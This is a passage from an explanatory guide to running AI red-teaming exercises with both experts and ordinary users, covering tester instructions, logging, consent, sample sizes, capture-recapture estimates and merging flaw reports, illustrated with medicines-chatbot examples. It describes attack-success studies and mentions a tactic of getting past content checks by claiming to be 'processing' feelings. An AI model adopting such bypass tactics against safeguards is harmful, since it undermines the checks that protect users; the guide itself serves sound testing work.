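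Both groups should have the same time and access, or nobody can tell what the expertise contributed. In the Singapore exercise, everyone used one web platform, and the organisers checked logins and model assignments before the start. They also gave the models codenames, such as Kai and Nebula Whisper, so that testers' opinions of the companies wouldn't affect their testing.

Codenames don't always hide a model's identity, though. In a blog post called *Red Teaming*, a participant in the ARIA exercise noted that it was very easy to get a language model to reveal its "secret identity". Models are sometimes wrong about which model they are, but a wrong name can influence testers as much as the right one. Organisers who want to hide the name should first try asking the model for it.

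### Instructions

Instructions affect what testers look for, and organisers can easily change them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated. It found that the instructions and the set-up around them varied in thirteen ways, including length, the use of examples and whether they defined harm. Some testers got little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others got a detailed list of categories.

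The researchers then ran an experiment in which a language model rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for human testers. It adapted each set to three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. For physical harm, for example, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest named instructions for making the poison ricin. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set and tried them on five models or versions, one of which was the same model as the attacker. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results, and another model judged which had succeeded.

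Attacks succeeded 18.3 per cent of the time with the broadest instructions, 16.1 per cent with the middle level and 17.3 per cent with the narrowest. They succeeded more often with short and long instructions (18.0 and 19.2 per cent) than with medium-length ones (14.9 per cent). The largest difference was between instructions with examples (21.7 per cent) and those without (14.4 per cent). Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1 per cent) than when they didn't (18.7 per cent).

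The evidence on breadth is stronger than the evidence on examples and definitions, because the researchers deliberately varied how precisely each set named the harm. Whether a set contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five original exercises it came from, so something else about those exercises could explain the difference. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the work with a more advanced commercial model.

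Nobody has shown that these findings apply to people. All the attackers were language models, and the researchers say simulations can't replace studies with human participants. One of their explanations for the poor results with definitions is that a formal definition may trigger a safety refusal, but a pharmacist wouldn't refuse to continue after reading a definition of a dangerous drug interaction. The success rate measures how often attacks worked, not how many different failures they revealed, so people given an example might succeed more often just by copying it.

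In Singapore, IMDA's guide for testers may have influenced the prompts they wrote. The guide included a prompt that described two students and told the model it must choose the one more naturally gifted at maths. Several of the published outputs came from similar forced choices, including one in which the tester begged the model to pick the prettiest of three people from different parts of South Korea. IMDA later listed such prompts as a limitation, because a model might just be choosing the first option. No group tested with different instructions, so nobody knows how much effect the guide had.

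The same guide asked testers to act like ordinary users, but suggested getting past some content checks by telling the model they were "processing" their feelings. Few ordinary users would think of doing this, which weakens IMDA's conclusion that cultural bias is not uncommon in everyday use.

It seems safest to give both groups the same core instructions, since the effects of different wording could be mistaken for differences between experts and lay people. Customers may do better with a situation, such as "You have a cold and you've already taken something for it", than with a sample prompt, because a situation leaves them to find their own words. Trying two versions on a few people beforehand would show whether either one makes everyone ask the same thing. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them if the full text could help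 people misuse a system.

### Logging, payment and consent

The organisers should save every conversation, or they will miss failures that the tester didn't notice, like the one with the sachet. Schwartz and colleagues required every application in the ARIA pilot to let NIST capture its logs. Each record should also include the date, the version of the system and whether the tester was an expert or a layperson.

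Testers should explain each finding in a sentence or two. In Singapore, the Thai team gave a model a false and insulting definition of an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. The idiom often describes someone clever or experienced, but a reviewer who didn't know that could have read the conversation and seen nothing wrong.

The way testers are rewarded influences how they spend their time. Feffer and colleagues found exercises that offered fixed pay, prize money or only the chance to contribute to AI safety. In Singapore, a successful attempt earned three points if it took one prompt, one point if it took three and nothing if it took more. IMDA wanted short prompts that it could reuse in an automated test, and 86.1 per cent of the accepted outputs from in-person testing took a single prompt. The scoring had encouraged testers to stop after one prompt, though the agency presents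 this figure as evidence that bias is easy to produce. It also left almost no chance of finding failures that develop over a long conversation.

The pharmacy chain would do better to pay people for their time, so that a customer who finds nothing still gets paid and has no reason to send in the same complaint ten times. If it wants to offer bonuses, it could reward new kinds of failure, as Singapore did with extra points for variety.

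Before they agree to take part, testers need to know what the organisers will record, who will read it and what will happen to the results. The ARIA plan required approval from NIST's research protections office before enrolment for field testing began. Customers in a red team may reveal as much about themselves as field testers do, so the chain should consider a similar review. Singapore's guide asked testers not to enter information that could identify them or anyone they knew. Customers testing the chatbot could describe a real situation but change the names, dates and places.

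The agreement should also cover publication. The CAMLIS participants spent time writing a report that the public has never seen, and a tester might reasonably want to know in advance that this could happen.

Some of the material will be upsetting. Feffer and colleagues used no human testers, but the researchers who reviewed the outputs still read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm. Annotators therefore need as much care as testers, and possibly more, since they read everyone's worst examples one after another. Exercises on bias may also ask people to provoke insults about their own group. Sensible precautions include describing the material beforehand, letting people refuse a topic without losing pay, limiting the hours anyone spends on the worst of it and giving them someone to talk to.

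### Coordination during testing

Organisers can keep testers from crowding into the easy topics by assigning areas or rewarding people for covering several. Singapore did some of both, giving each country three models and offering extra points for success in at least four of the five categories of bias. The four main categories each accounted for between 19.0 and 26.1 per cent of the accepted outputs from in-person testing, and the open category for problems particular to one country accounted for 9.5 per cent. The spread was fairly even, but without a comparison group nobody can say how much of that was due to the points.

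The pharmacy chain could assign each pharmacist a group of medicines and each customer a few everyday situations, then leave part of the session free so that people can follow up anything unexpected. A coordinator should read the reports as they come in and move people when an area has had plenty of attention. The coordinator should not tell customers what the others have found until they have finished testing alone.

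The system should stay the same throughout the exercise. If customers find a failure on Monday and pharmacists can't reproduce it on Tuesday, after the developers have updated the chatbot, the two groups may really disagree or the update may have caused the difference. The ARIA plan required applications to reset to the same starting state for each session and to keep that state unchanged for the whole test.

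Even careful organisers can lose track of model versions. IMDA's team decided which countries would test which models based partly on the languages each model supported. It researched language support for Aya Expanse-8B and Llama 3.2-1B, but the testers used Aya 23-8B and Llama 3.1-70B.

A system's answers can vary even when its version stays the same. In Singapore's 2026 exercise, the same prompt sometimes got an application to reveal its data and sometimes didn't. Testers should therefore repeat a prompt before concluding that the system has changed. If someone finds a dangerous error in a chatbot that customers already use, the developers should correct the public version at once and keep an unchanged copy for the exercise.

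Finally, testing can look like misuse. A pharmacist who asks how much paracetamol would kill someone may set off an alarm or lead the model's supplier to close the account. The organisers therefore need the supplier's permission beforehand, and they may not get it. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, received no reply and left those models out.

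The simplest solution is a separate copy of the chatbot with its own accounts. Singapore used a separate platform for people with approved access, and the CAMLIS teams had a dedicated testing interface. If the pharmacy chain has to use the live service, it should label the test accounts and give the list to the staff who watch for misuse. It should also keep the test conversations out of its usage figures, which could otherwise overstate how often customers ask about poisoning.

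Accounts labelled as test accounts should still be monitored, because someone could steal one or a tester could be in real trouble. If someone writes from a test account that they have just taken forty tablets, a member of staff should phone to find out whether it's true.

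## How many experts and how many ordinary users are needed?

There is no standard number of experts or ordinary users for a mixed exercise. But organisers can estimate how likely a team of a given size is to find a particular flaw, using a formula from usability research, which studies how easily people can use software. If each tester has a chance p of finding the flaw and the testers work independently, the chance that at least one of n testers finds it is

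1 − (1 − p)^n

Each tester misses the flaw with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one tester finds it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this formula to user tests of five interfaces and evaluators' inspections of six others. On average, one person had a 0.31 chance of finding a given problem. At that rate, five people find 84 per cent of the problems, which is the basis for the popular rule that five test users are enough. But the chance varied widely, and for one office system it was only 0.12, so five people would find 47 per cent.

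Nielsen and Landauer point out that a user test reveals a problem only if the user runs into it and the experimenter notices. Similarly, the probability p that a tester finds a given flaw in a chatbot is the chance of provoking the flaw multiplied by the chance of recognising it once it appears.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Five pharmacists and 200 customers test the pharmacy chain's medicines chatbot, which has a medical flaw. Each pharmacist has a 40 per cent chance of finding the flaw, so the chance that at least one of the five will find it is 92 per cent.

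Each customer has a 0.02 chance of provoking the flaw but would recognise it only one time in ten, so p is 0.002. The chance that at least one of the 200 customers reports it is 33 per cent. If pharmacists read the customers' conversations and recognise the flaw nine times in ten, p rises to 0.018 and the chance of finding the flaw to 97 per cent.

The formula also gives the number of testers needed for a 95 per cent chance:

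| Who tests and who judges | Chance per tester | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists test and judge | 0.40 | 6 |
| Customers test, pharmacists read everything | 0.018 | 165 |
| Customers test and judge | 0.002 | 1,497 |

A pharmacist has to read 200 conversations, which takes nearly 17 hours at five minutes each. Reading a random half would take about eight hours and give an 84 per cent chance of finding the flaw.

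These figures assume that the reader has an independent nine-in-ten chance of recognising the flaw each time it appears. But if one pharmacist reads every conversation and doesn't know that a particular cold remedy contains paracetamol, she will miss the flaw every time. If "nine in ten" means that nine pharmacists out of ten would know about the remedy, the chance of finding the flaw falls from 97 to 88 per cent, and no number of extra customers could raise it above 90. Having a second pharmacist read the conversations too would help.

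The chain could measure how well its readers do by adding known bad answers to the conversations. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes a similar proposal from 1972 to plant artificial defects in a program and count how many the software testers found. Critics objected that planted defects are easier to find than natural ones. The chain should therefore use real mistakes from earlier testing where it can, and treat the result as an optimistic estimate.

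In this example the pharmacists hardly need the customers, because they find the flaw easily themselves. A flaw that depends on wording, like the one with the cold and flu sachet, could be harder for them to find. Suppose a pharmacist would provoke it only one time in a hundred. Five pharmacists would then have about a 4 per cent chance of finding it, and the chain would need about 400 pharmacists to match the 200 customers whose conversations pharmacists read. This calculation supports using lay testers, but nobody seems to have measured how often either group provokes such flaws.

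### Where the formula misleads

The formula is too optimistic when some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose a chatbot has two flaws, and each tester has a 0.60 probability of finding the first and a 0.02 probability of finding the second. The average probability is 0.31, so the formula predicts that five testers will find 84 per cent of the flaws. They will almost certainly find the easy one but have a 10 per cent chance of finding the hard one, so on average they find 54 per cent. Organisers should therefore base the calculation on the hardest flaw they would be unwilling to miss, even though they can only guess at its p.

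*Why and when five test users aren't enough* criticises the formula for making unwarranted assumptions about individual differences, and the five-user rule for relying on an optimistic value of p. When its authors re-examined some of their own data, they found that the formula held for simple counts of problems but could be highly misleading once they considered how frequent and severe the problems were. Nielsen (2000) himself wrote that the formula holds only for comparable users who will use a website in fairly similar ways, and that a site with very different groups of users needs more testers. Pharmacists and customers therefore need separate calculations.

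The closest this research comes to comparing experts with lay people is *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992), which compared three groups evaluating a telephone banking system. Non-specialists had a 0.21 chance of finding a given problem, usability specialists 0.38, and "double experts", who also knew that kind of interface, 0.58. By the formula, five non-specialists would find 69 per cent of the problems, five usability specialists 91 per cent, and five double experts 99 per cent.

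The figure of 69 per cent overstates how well the non-specialists did, because it seems to be a share of a shorter list of problems. When Nielsen and Landauer fitted the formula to each group's results, they estimated that the system had 12 problems in total from the non-specialists' results and 16 from those of each specialist group. A calculation based on one group's findings can leave out problems that the group is very unlikely to find, and this could be as true of pharmacists as of customers. But these non-specialists judged an interface against a set of design principles rather than using it for their own banking, so their results are only a rough guide to how customers would do with a chatbot.

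In the same research, evaluators were more likely to find major problems than minor ones. I wouldn't count on this with a medicines chatbot, because a dangerous answer can look as reasonable as a safe one.

### When can testing stop?

The same formula gives an idea of how reassuring it is when testers find nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred, it takes 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no harm below 5 per cent. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, it takes about 30,000. Two hundred customers asking a few questions each could rule out a common flaw, but would provide very little evidence about a rare and possibly fatal one.

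Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, also notes that scoring answers more strictly can raise the rate of detected harm, so fewer prompts are needed. In the worked example, each customer was nine times as likely to reveal the flaw when pharmacists read the conversations. Having pharmacists read them would be far cheaper than recruiting nine times as many customers.

If the testers do find flaws, the organisers will want to know how likely the next conversation is to reveal a new one. They can estimate this with a method from 1953, originally used for counting species, by dividing the number of flaws found exactly once by the number of conversations. If testers find 12 such flaws in 200 conversations, the next conversation has about a 6 per cent chance of revealing a new flaw.

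Ordinary margins of error become unreliable if organisers check this figure after every session and stop when it looks low enough, as they will be tempted to do. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of people working with coding agents, it was tighter than limits based on the 1953 method.

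Their method needs a consistent rule for deciding when a failure is new. Its basic form also assumes that the test sessions are a random sample of the tasks the system will face after launch, though Li and colleagues extend it to samples that differ from real use in a known way. Customers trying to break a chatbot are not a random sample of its future users, so without such a correction their results can predict only what the next tester will find.

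Nielsen and Landauer suggest stopping when the next tester would cost more than the likely value of the problems that tester would find. Using invented but plausible costs for a medium-sized project, they estimate that this happens at about 15 users, although the benefit per dollar is highest at three or four. They recommend testing early versions less thoroughly, since each round of fixes can introduce new problems. The pharmacy chain could likewise run several small rounds and save its largest group of customers for the version it expects to launch.

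### Using the overlap to estimate what nobody found

When two groups test the same system separately, the number of flaws they both find gives a clue to how many neither found. Biologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in a later catch are marked.

Suppose the pharmacists find 30 flaws, the customers find 40, and 12 of these are the same. The customers found 12 of the pharmacists' 30, or 40 per cent. If they also found 40 per cent of all the flaws, their 40 flaws imply a total of 100. The calculation, called the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, is

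30 × 40 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the groups found 58 different flaws (30 + 40 − 12), so an estimated 42 remain unseen.

This works only if customers are just as likely to find a flaw that a pharmacist found as one that pharmacists missed. A mixed exercise can break that condition in two ways.

If the groups tend to find different kinds of flaws, the estimate is too high. For example, suppose the chatbot has 100 flaws, half in drug interactions and half in its handling of vague questions. The pharmacists find 60 per cent of the interaction flaws and 10 per cent of the others, and the customers do the reverse. Each group finds 35 flaws, but only 6 are found by both, so the estimate is 204 instead of 100.

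If both groups find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 20 easy flaws, of which each group finds 90 per cent, and 180 hard ones, of which each finds 10 per cent. Each group finds 36 flaws, 18 of which both find, so the estimate is 72 when the true total is 200. Together the groups have found 54 different flaws, so the chain would think 18 remained when the real number was 146.

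Both effects could occur in the same exercise, and the organisers wouldn't know which was larger. Organisers invite customers because they may find different flaws, so a mixed exercise that works well is likely to violate the method's main assumption.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the 1970s and have had some of the same difficulties. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated pairs of inspectors checking documents that each contained 30 defects, running 1,000 inspections for each of 48 combinations of inspector ability and defect difficulty. They recommend a variant of the formula that adjusts for small numbers, which would lower the estimate in the pharmacy example from 100 flaws to 97. Even this variant generally underestimated the number of defects, especially when the two inspectors found few of the same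 ones. They also advise against having the two inspectors look for different defects, which is a problem for an exercise that pairs pharmacists with customers.

Briand and colleagues tested estimation methods on real inspections by NASA software professionals, using documents whose defects the researchers already knew. The estimates tended to be too low, and none of the methods was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three inspectors, the best method's estimate was typically 27 per cent too low. Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues report better results in *Estimating the number of components with defects*, where capture-recapture and related methods worked "quite well" in a case study of software releases.

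Counting all the pharmacists as one inspector and all the customers as another gives only two inspectors, fewer than Briand and colleagues would accept. It would be better to count each of the five pharmacists as a separate inspector and estimate how many flaws pharmacists could find. The chain could divide the customers into five batches of 40 and make a separate estimate for customers. Comparing people with similar knowledge reduces the problem of inspectors looking in different places, although some flaws will still be easier to find than others.

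A rough estimate may be good enough, because the chain mainly needs to decide whether to keep testing. El-Emam and Laitenberger point out that an estimate can be 20 per cent too low and still lead to the right decision. If the chain's estimates range from 30 to 60 unseen flaws, it should keep testing either way.

All these methods depend on knowing how many times each flaw was reported and by whom. Organisers should therefore count duplicates before merging them, and record which testers reported each flaw. Mistakes in matching reports change the estimate considerably. If reviewers notice only 8 of the 12 shared flaws, the estimated total rises from 100 to 150. If they notice all 12 but wrongly match four other pairs, it falls to 75.

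### Do diverse groups beat expert ones?

A more general argument for inviting ordinary users comes from a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". It concerns a large pool of problem-solvers who take turns improving a solution. None of them can always reach the best solution alone, but wherever one gets stuck, another can make progress. Under these and some further conditions, a large enough team picked at random from the pool will almost certainly beat a team of the same size made up of its best individuals.

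The result depends on an unusual feature of the pool, which contains many copies of each problem-solver. If the pool is big enough, the "best" team consists entirely of copies of one person, who all get stuck in the same place. The random team has a mixture of people, so it can keep going.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the Hong-Page theorem was mathematically trivial and didn't justify claims about real groups. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) defends her criticism against Page's reply. It gives counterexamples to the theorem when some of the assumptions are removed, and proves an opposite theorem, "Ability trumps diversity", by changing the assumptions. If reasonable-sounding assumptions can produce either result, a pharmacy chain can't use the theorem to decide whom to recruit.

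Pharmacists with similar training share some blind spots, so the idea behind the theorem has some value. But they aren't identical, and five of them will usually try different things. A bigger problem for red teaming is that everyone in Hong and Page's pool can tell a better solution from a worse one. Customers often can't, so a varied group of them may provoke many flaws but report few of them.

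The chain can get better evidence from its own chatbot. After the first five pharmacists and 200 customers finish, the chain could add one pharmacist and 40 customers and have pharmacists read the new conversations. It could then count how many new flaws the added pharmacist and the added customers each revealed per hour of pharmacists' time. If the customers revealed more per hour, the chain should recruit more customers for the next round.

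## How are separate findings turned into one list?

Turning testers' reports into one list takes eight steps. The team records each finding, reproduces it, splits reports that make several claims, matches the claims to known flaws, decides which flaws are systematic, rates how serious they are, assigns each one an owner, and tells the testers what happened. The steps come partly from proposals for reporting AI flaws and partly from software security. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on an exercise that includes both experts and ordinary users.

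To illustrate each step, suppose a hospital has built a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines, and patients and staff are testing it. They submit six reports in one afternoon.

| Tester | Report |
|---|---|
| Patient | "Forgot this morning's apixaban and it told me to have two tonight." |
| Patient | "Says I can catch up on my blood thinner. My nurse told me never to do that." |
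| Patient | "Wrong about my Eliquis." |
| Pharmacist | "Recommends double dose after missed anticoagulant. Risk of major bleeding across the class." |
| Patient | "Having a tooth out tomorrow, asked if I should stop my blood thinner. Wouldn't tell me. Useless." |
| Doctor | "Read the tooth conversation. Right to refuse. But further up it tells him to double up after a missed dose." |

Anticoagulants, or blood thinners, make blood clot less easily. One is apixaban, sold as Eliquis. The second patient takes another, warfarin. Someone who misses a dose shouldn't double the next one, because too much of the drug can cause serious bleeding.

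### Recording the finding

The tester's own description is rarely enough. "Wrong about my Eliquis" leaves out what the patient asked and what the chatbot answered. Her saved conversation shows that she had missed a dose and that the chatbot told her to take two tablets together. In a saved conversation, the doctor also noticed bad advice that the dental patient had read without objecting.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a report form with four parts. The first identifies the developer, the system and the person reporting. The second describes the flaw and classifies it as one-off or systematic. The third explains how the behaviour contradicts the model card, the developer's document describing the system's purpose and limits. The fourth gives sample inputs and the resulting outputs.

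A pharmacist could probably complete all four parts. The patient who takes Eliquis saw only one mistake, so she can't know whether it is systematic, and she has almost certainly never read a model card.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Here again, people who report flaws wanted short forms, while the organisations that receive the reports wanted detail. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version and how the person had accessed it, for example through a website or another company's product. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to free text.

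Longpre and colleagues' own form requires six fields and can grow to about 30, depending on earlier answers. Security researchers who tried it asked for an "unknown" option for questions that need specialist knowledge, as long as the design doesn't lead everyone to choose it. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the form brings in more reports or speeds up sorting them. They consulted developers, researchers and other professionals, so the form may still be too hard for patients.

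The hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by not asking patients for anything that software or staff can supply:

| Information | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Full conversation, date, chatbot version, app or website | The testing software |
| Patient or professional, and relevant experience | The organisers, at recruitment |
| What went wrong and what the chatbot should have said | The tester, with "don't know" allowed |
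| Whether anyone has acted on the answer | The tester |
| Drug class and possible harm | The tester if qualified, otherwise a pharmacist |

Someone needs to immediately read the answer about whether the patient acted on the advice. If the first patient took two apixaban tablets, a staff member should phone her before anyone starts sorting reports.

### Reproducing it

A reviewer next repeats the conversation several times on the same version of the chatbot, starting a new session each time. The reviewer should use the tester's exact words, because tidied-up wording may get the correct answer and make the patient seem mistaken.

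A report may be true even if the team can't reproduce it. Cattell and colleagues point out that users usually can't see which version of a system they are using, and that a problem can't be reproduced once the developer has fixed it. The team should mark such a report "not reproduced" and keep it in case someone else reports the same problem.

Some evidence from computer security supports keeping doubtful reports. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had 24 combinations of AI model and supporting software search one program's code for flaws. Each model then reviewed its own reports. One part of the study examined 1,232 reports that the models had rejected, and later review found that 680 were correct. Many of these only repeated a flaw that the same model had kept in another report, but discarding them all would have lost some flaws altogether.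 A patient could make the same mistake if she dismisses a problem because she thinks she misread the chatbot's answer.

Galea Curmi and Wilde also grade the evidence for each finding on six levels, from weakest to strongest. At the first, a model has reported a flaw and nobody has checked it. At the second, the same model has rechecked the report and upheld it. At the third, a different model has reviewed the report without refuting it. At the fourth, a working demonstration reproduces the flaw, and at the fifth, that demonstration works on the faulty code but not on the corrected code. At the sixth, the program's maintainers or a public catalogue of vulnerabilities have confirmed the flaw.

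The hospital could use a simpler version: reported, reproduced, confirmed as wrong by a pharmacist, and gone after the fix. Grading the evidence this way would help stop reviewers from accepting a report because a pharmacist made it or doubting one because it came from a patient. The pharmacist's claim about bleeding would still need a source or a colleague's agreement, and her example would have to be reproduced.

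In the invented case, the reviewer takes one conversation from each of the three patients who complained about missed doses, one from the pharmacist and one from the dental patient, and runs each conversation ten times. The chatbot recommends a double dose in 31 of the 50 runs. It also declines every time to advise the dental patient on stopping his medicine.

### Splitting reports

The doctor reported that the refusal was right and the dose advice was wrong. If the team files the whole report under "refusal correct", nobody working on missed doses will see her warning. Splitting the report into two claims gives the team seven claims from six reports.

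Each claim should keep a link to the original report, as it does in Galea Curmi and Wilde's procedure. Otherwise, one person's report split into seven claims could look like reports from seven people. The links also let a reviewer return to the whole report if a claim makes little sense alone.

It isn't always obvious how to split a message into separate flaws. A patient might send one message about everything that annoyed her, from bad advice to small print. A pharmacist might write that the chatbot recommended a double dose, didn't ask about kidney disease and didn't list the signs of bleeding. Galea Curmi and Wilde refer to a "one-fix rule", which presumably means that complaints count as one flaw if a single fix would resolve them all. Under that rule, the small print is a separate flaw. The missing list of bleeding signs may not be, because a patient who had received the correct advice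 might not have needed it. The failure to ask about kidney disease probably needs its own fix.

### Why matching is hard

The team now has to decide which of the seven claims describe the same flaw. Wording is an unreliable guide, because people may describe one flaw in different words or separate flaws in similar words. For example, two of the patients mention a "blood thinner", but one is complaining about missed doses and the other about the refusal.

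A more basic difficulty is that developers need to find causes but testers see symptoms, and one cause can produce many symptoms. Suppose the hospital's written instructions to the chatbot include the line "If a patient misses a dose, they can take it with the next one." That line could cause bad advice about anticoagulants, insulin and sleeping tablets, which testers would probably report as three different problems.

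The same symptom can also have several causes. The patient who takes Eliquis might have received the bad advice because the chatbot mistook the brand name for another medicine. If so, removing the line about missed doses wouldn't help her, and merging her report with the others would hide a flaw that still needed fixing.

Every merger is provisional until the team has tested these explanations, which it can do by changing one thing at a time. It replaces "Eliquis" with "apixaban" in her conversation and gets the same bad advice, so the brand name probably isn't the cause. Then it deletes the line about missed doses from a test copy of the chatbot and runs all five conversations again. If the double-dose advice disappears from all five, one entry on the list is enough, but if it persists in one, that conversation needs its own entry.

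### What usability research found about agreement

People who look for problems in software often find different ones, even when they have the same training and material. Usability researchers call this the evaluator effect. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators analysed the same four videotaped sessions of people using a system and listed 93 different problems between them. Only 20 per cent of these problems were found by all four evaluators, and 46 per cent were each found by only one.

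To compare studies, researchers often use a measure called any-two agreement:

problems both evaluators found ÷ all the different problems the two of them found

For example, if one pharmacist lists ten problems with the chatbot, another lists eight, and four appear on both lists, they have listed 14 different problems between them. Their agreement is 4 ÷ 14, or 29 per cent. With more than two evaluators, researchers calculate this for every pair and take the average.

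*The evaluator effect* (2003) reviewed eleven studies and found that average agreement between evaluators who had used the same method on the same system ranged from 5 to 65 per cent. The effect appeared among both novice and experienced evaluators. Sauro's later and larger review, *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, collected 33 results and found median agreement of 27 per cent overall and 59 per cent where evaluators had watched exactly the same participants. The hospital should therefore expect two people to find different problems in the same saved conversations, though their findings will probably differ less than if each had tested the chatbot separately.

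Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how reviewers match problems. If a reviewer recognises only two of the four problems that the pharmacists share, the same lists seem to contain 16 different problems, and the pharmacists' agreement falls from 29 to 12.5 per cent. Sauro found that only one study explained how its researchers had decided that two descriptions meant the same problem.

Who matches the problems may also affect the result. Sauro reports that in a 2008 study by Kasper Hornbæk and Erik Frøkjær, agreement was 41 per cent when experts matched the problems individually and 47 per cent when students matched them in groups. Hornbæk and Frøkjær suggest treating matching as a way for people to make sense of the problems, without assuming that one correct matching exists. That fits the early stages of the hospital's work, when several ways of grouping the reports may be reasonable.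 But when developers later make a fix, they can check whether that one change solves the problem in every conversation in a group.

Clearer descriptions of problems might make them easier to match. *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing* (2006), by Capra, set out to develop guidelines for writing such descriptions. Sauro's list gives 37 per cent agreement for both the practitioners and the students in Capra's work, which is weak evidence that professional experience alone doesn't make people report the same problems.

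None of these studies compared patients with pharmacists, so we can't predict from them how far the two groups' reports on a chatbot would agree. Sauro notes that different perspectives help a team find more problems, so low agreement isn't necessarily bad. But the research shows that one person's sorting of the reports shouldn't be final. Two people, ideally a pharmacist and someone used to reading patients' messages, should sort them separately and discuss the differences.

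They also need written criteria. *The evaluator effect* links disagreement between evaluators to vague goals and procedures, and to definitions of a problem so vague that evaluators can accept anything as one. It concludes that organisers can't eliminate this disagreement and that the simplest way to cope is to use several evaluators.

### A matching procedure from software security

Galea Curmi and Wilde had to match thousands of reports, because different AI models described the same flaw in different words or placed it in different parts of the code. They call this the hardest part of enlarging their study. After splitting the reports into single claims, they worked in four stages:

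1. They used the file, line number, title and description in each claim to find possible matches on the existing list.
2. In a separate pass, they assigned the claim to a known flaw or proposed a new one.
3. They reviewed ambiguous matches.
4. They checked the whole list for flaws that they should have merged or split.

After further review and testing of the reports that models had rejected, 84 groups of findings remained. A final check of the whole list showed that only 27 flaws were new, and that the other findings repeated 55 flaws already on the list. Without this check, a team could easily have counted the same flaws again.

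Their finished list had 1,091 entries: 841 confirmed flaws, 243 false reports and 7 that remained uncertain. Keeping the false reports lets the team look up its earlier decision when someone repeats a claim. Each model run also got credit for a flaw only once, however many times it reported the flaw. The hospital could likewise count a complaint once when the same patient sends it in ten times.

Most of this procedure would work for a chatbot, but file names and line numbers wouldn't, because a bad answer has no obvious location in the code. The hospital needs other details to search by, such as the class of drug, the kind of question and the chatbot's advice. A pharmacist can add the drug class to patients' reports, which should take her a minute or so for each. "Eliquis", "apixaban" and "blood thinner" then all lead to the same part of the list:

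| Claims from | Drug class | Question | Chatbot's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three patients, the pharmacist and the doctor | Anticoagulant | Missed dose | Take two together | Don't double the dose |
| The dental patient and the doctor | Anticoagulant | Stopping before a tooth extraction | Ask the clinic | Disputed |

The procedure may not work as well with patients and pharmacists as it did with AI models. The models all described the same code in technical language, whereas a patient and a pharmacist may use very different words. Other AI models also did much of the reviewing, and Galea Curmi and Wilde give no overall error rate for their matching.

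Merging should never delete the original reports. A developer needs both the patients' conversations, which show how to produce the bad advice, and the pharmacist's note, which explains why it is dangerous and which other medicines to check. The merged entry should also show who reported the flaw and how often, for use in the overlap estimates.

### Deciding whether a flaw is systematic

Even a good chatbot will sometimes make a mistake, so the team must decide which failures deserve more than a note. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is of little use, since everyone expects some misses, but a report of an easy way to get any email past it is much more valuable. They add that some failures are unacceptable even once. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the judges at the DEF CON hacking conference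 in 2024 also relied on the difference between a single failure and a systematic flaw.

The hospital should set its thresholds before the reports arrive. It might count a clumsy explanation as a flaw if it occurs in more than one run in twenty, but count advice that could kill someone as a flaw after a single confirmed case. The double-dose advice, which appeared in 31 of 50 runs, meets either threshold.

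The team should decide which findings are one-offs only after matching, because patients usually report only the one conversation they had. The three patients' complaints about missed doses look like isolated mistakes when read separately, while a pharmacist who has tested the system on a dozen anticoagulants can show a pattern in a single report. If the team had thrown out apparent one-offs at the start, it would have lost the patients' reports and kept only the pharmacist's, with its more technical wording.

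The chatbot's refusal is also consistent, but it is a flaw only if it departs from the chatbot's intended behaviour. In Cattell and colleagues' process, the developer first checks that the examples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the stated intent. A tester whose report is rejected can appeal to an independent panel.

Sometimes the design documents don't settle the matter. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a review at the end of testing in which staff decide whether each example falls under an existing policy, whether it violates that policy, or whether the company needs a new one. The doctor recognised that the refusal followed the hospital's policy, which tells the chatbot to refer any question about stopping a medicine to the patient's clinic. But the clinic had closed and the patient's appointment was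 the next morning, a situation the policy doesn't cover.

The team should therefore record both positions and the reasons for them, rather than close the complaint just because a doctor disagrees with it. The doctor thinks the decision depends on the extraction and the patient's medical history, which the chatbot can't judge safely. The patient needed an answer that night and had nobody to ask. Both can be right, and whoever later decides on the policy will need to consider both.

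### Rating severity

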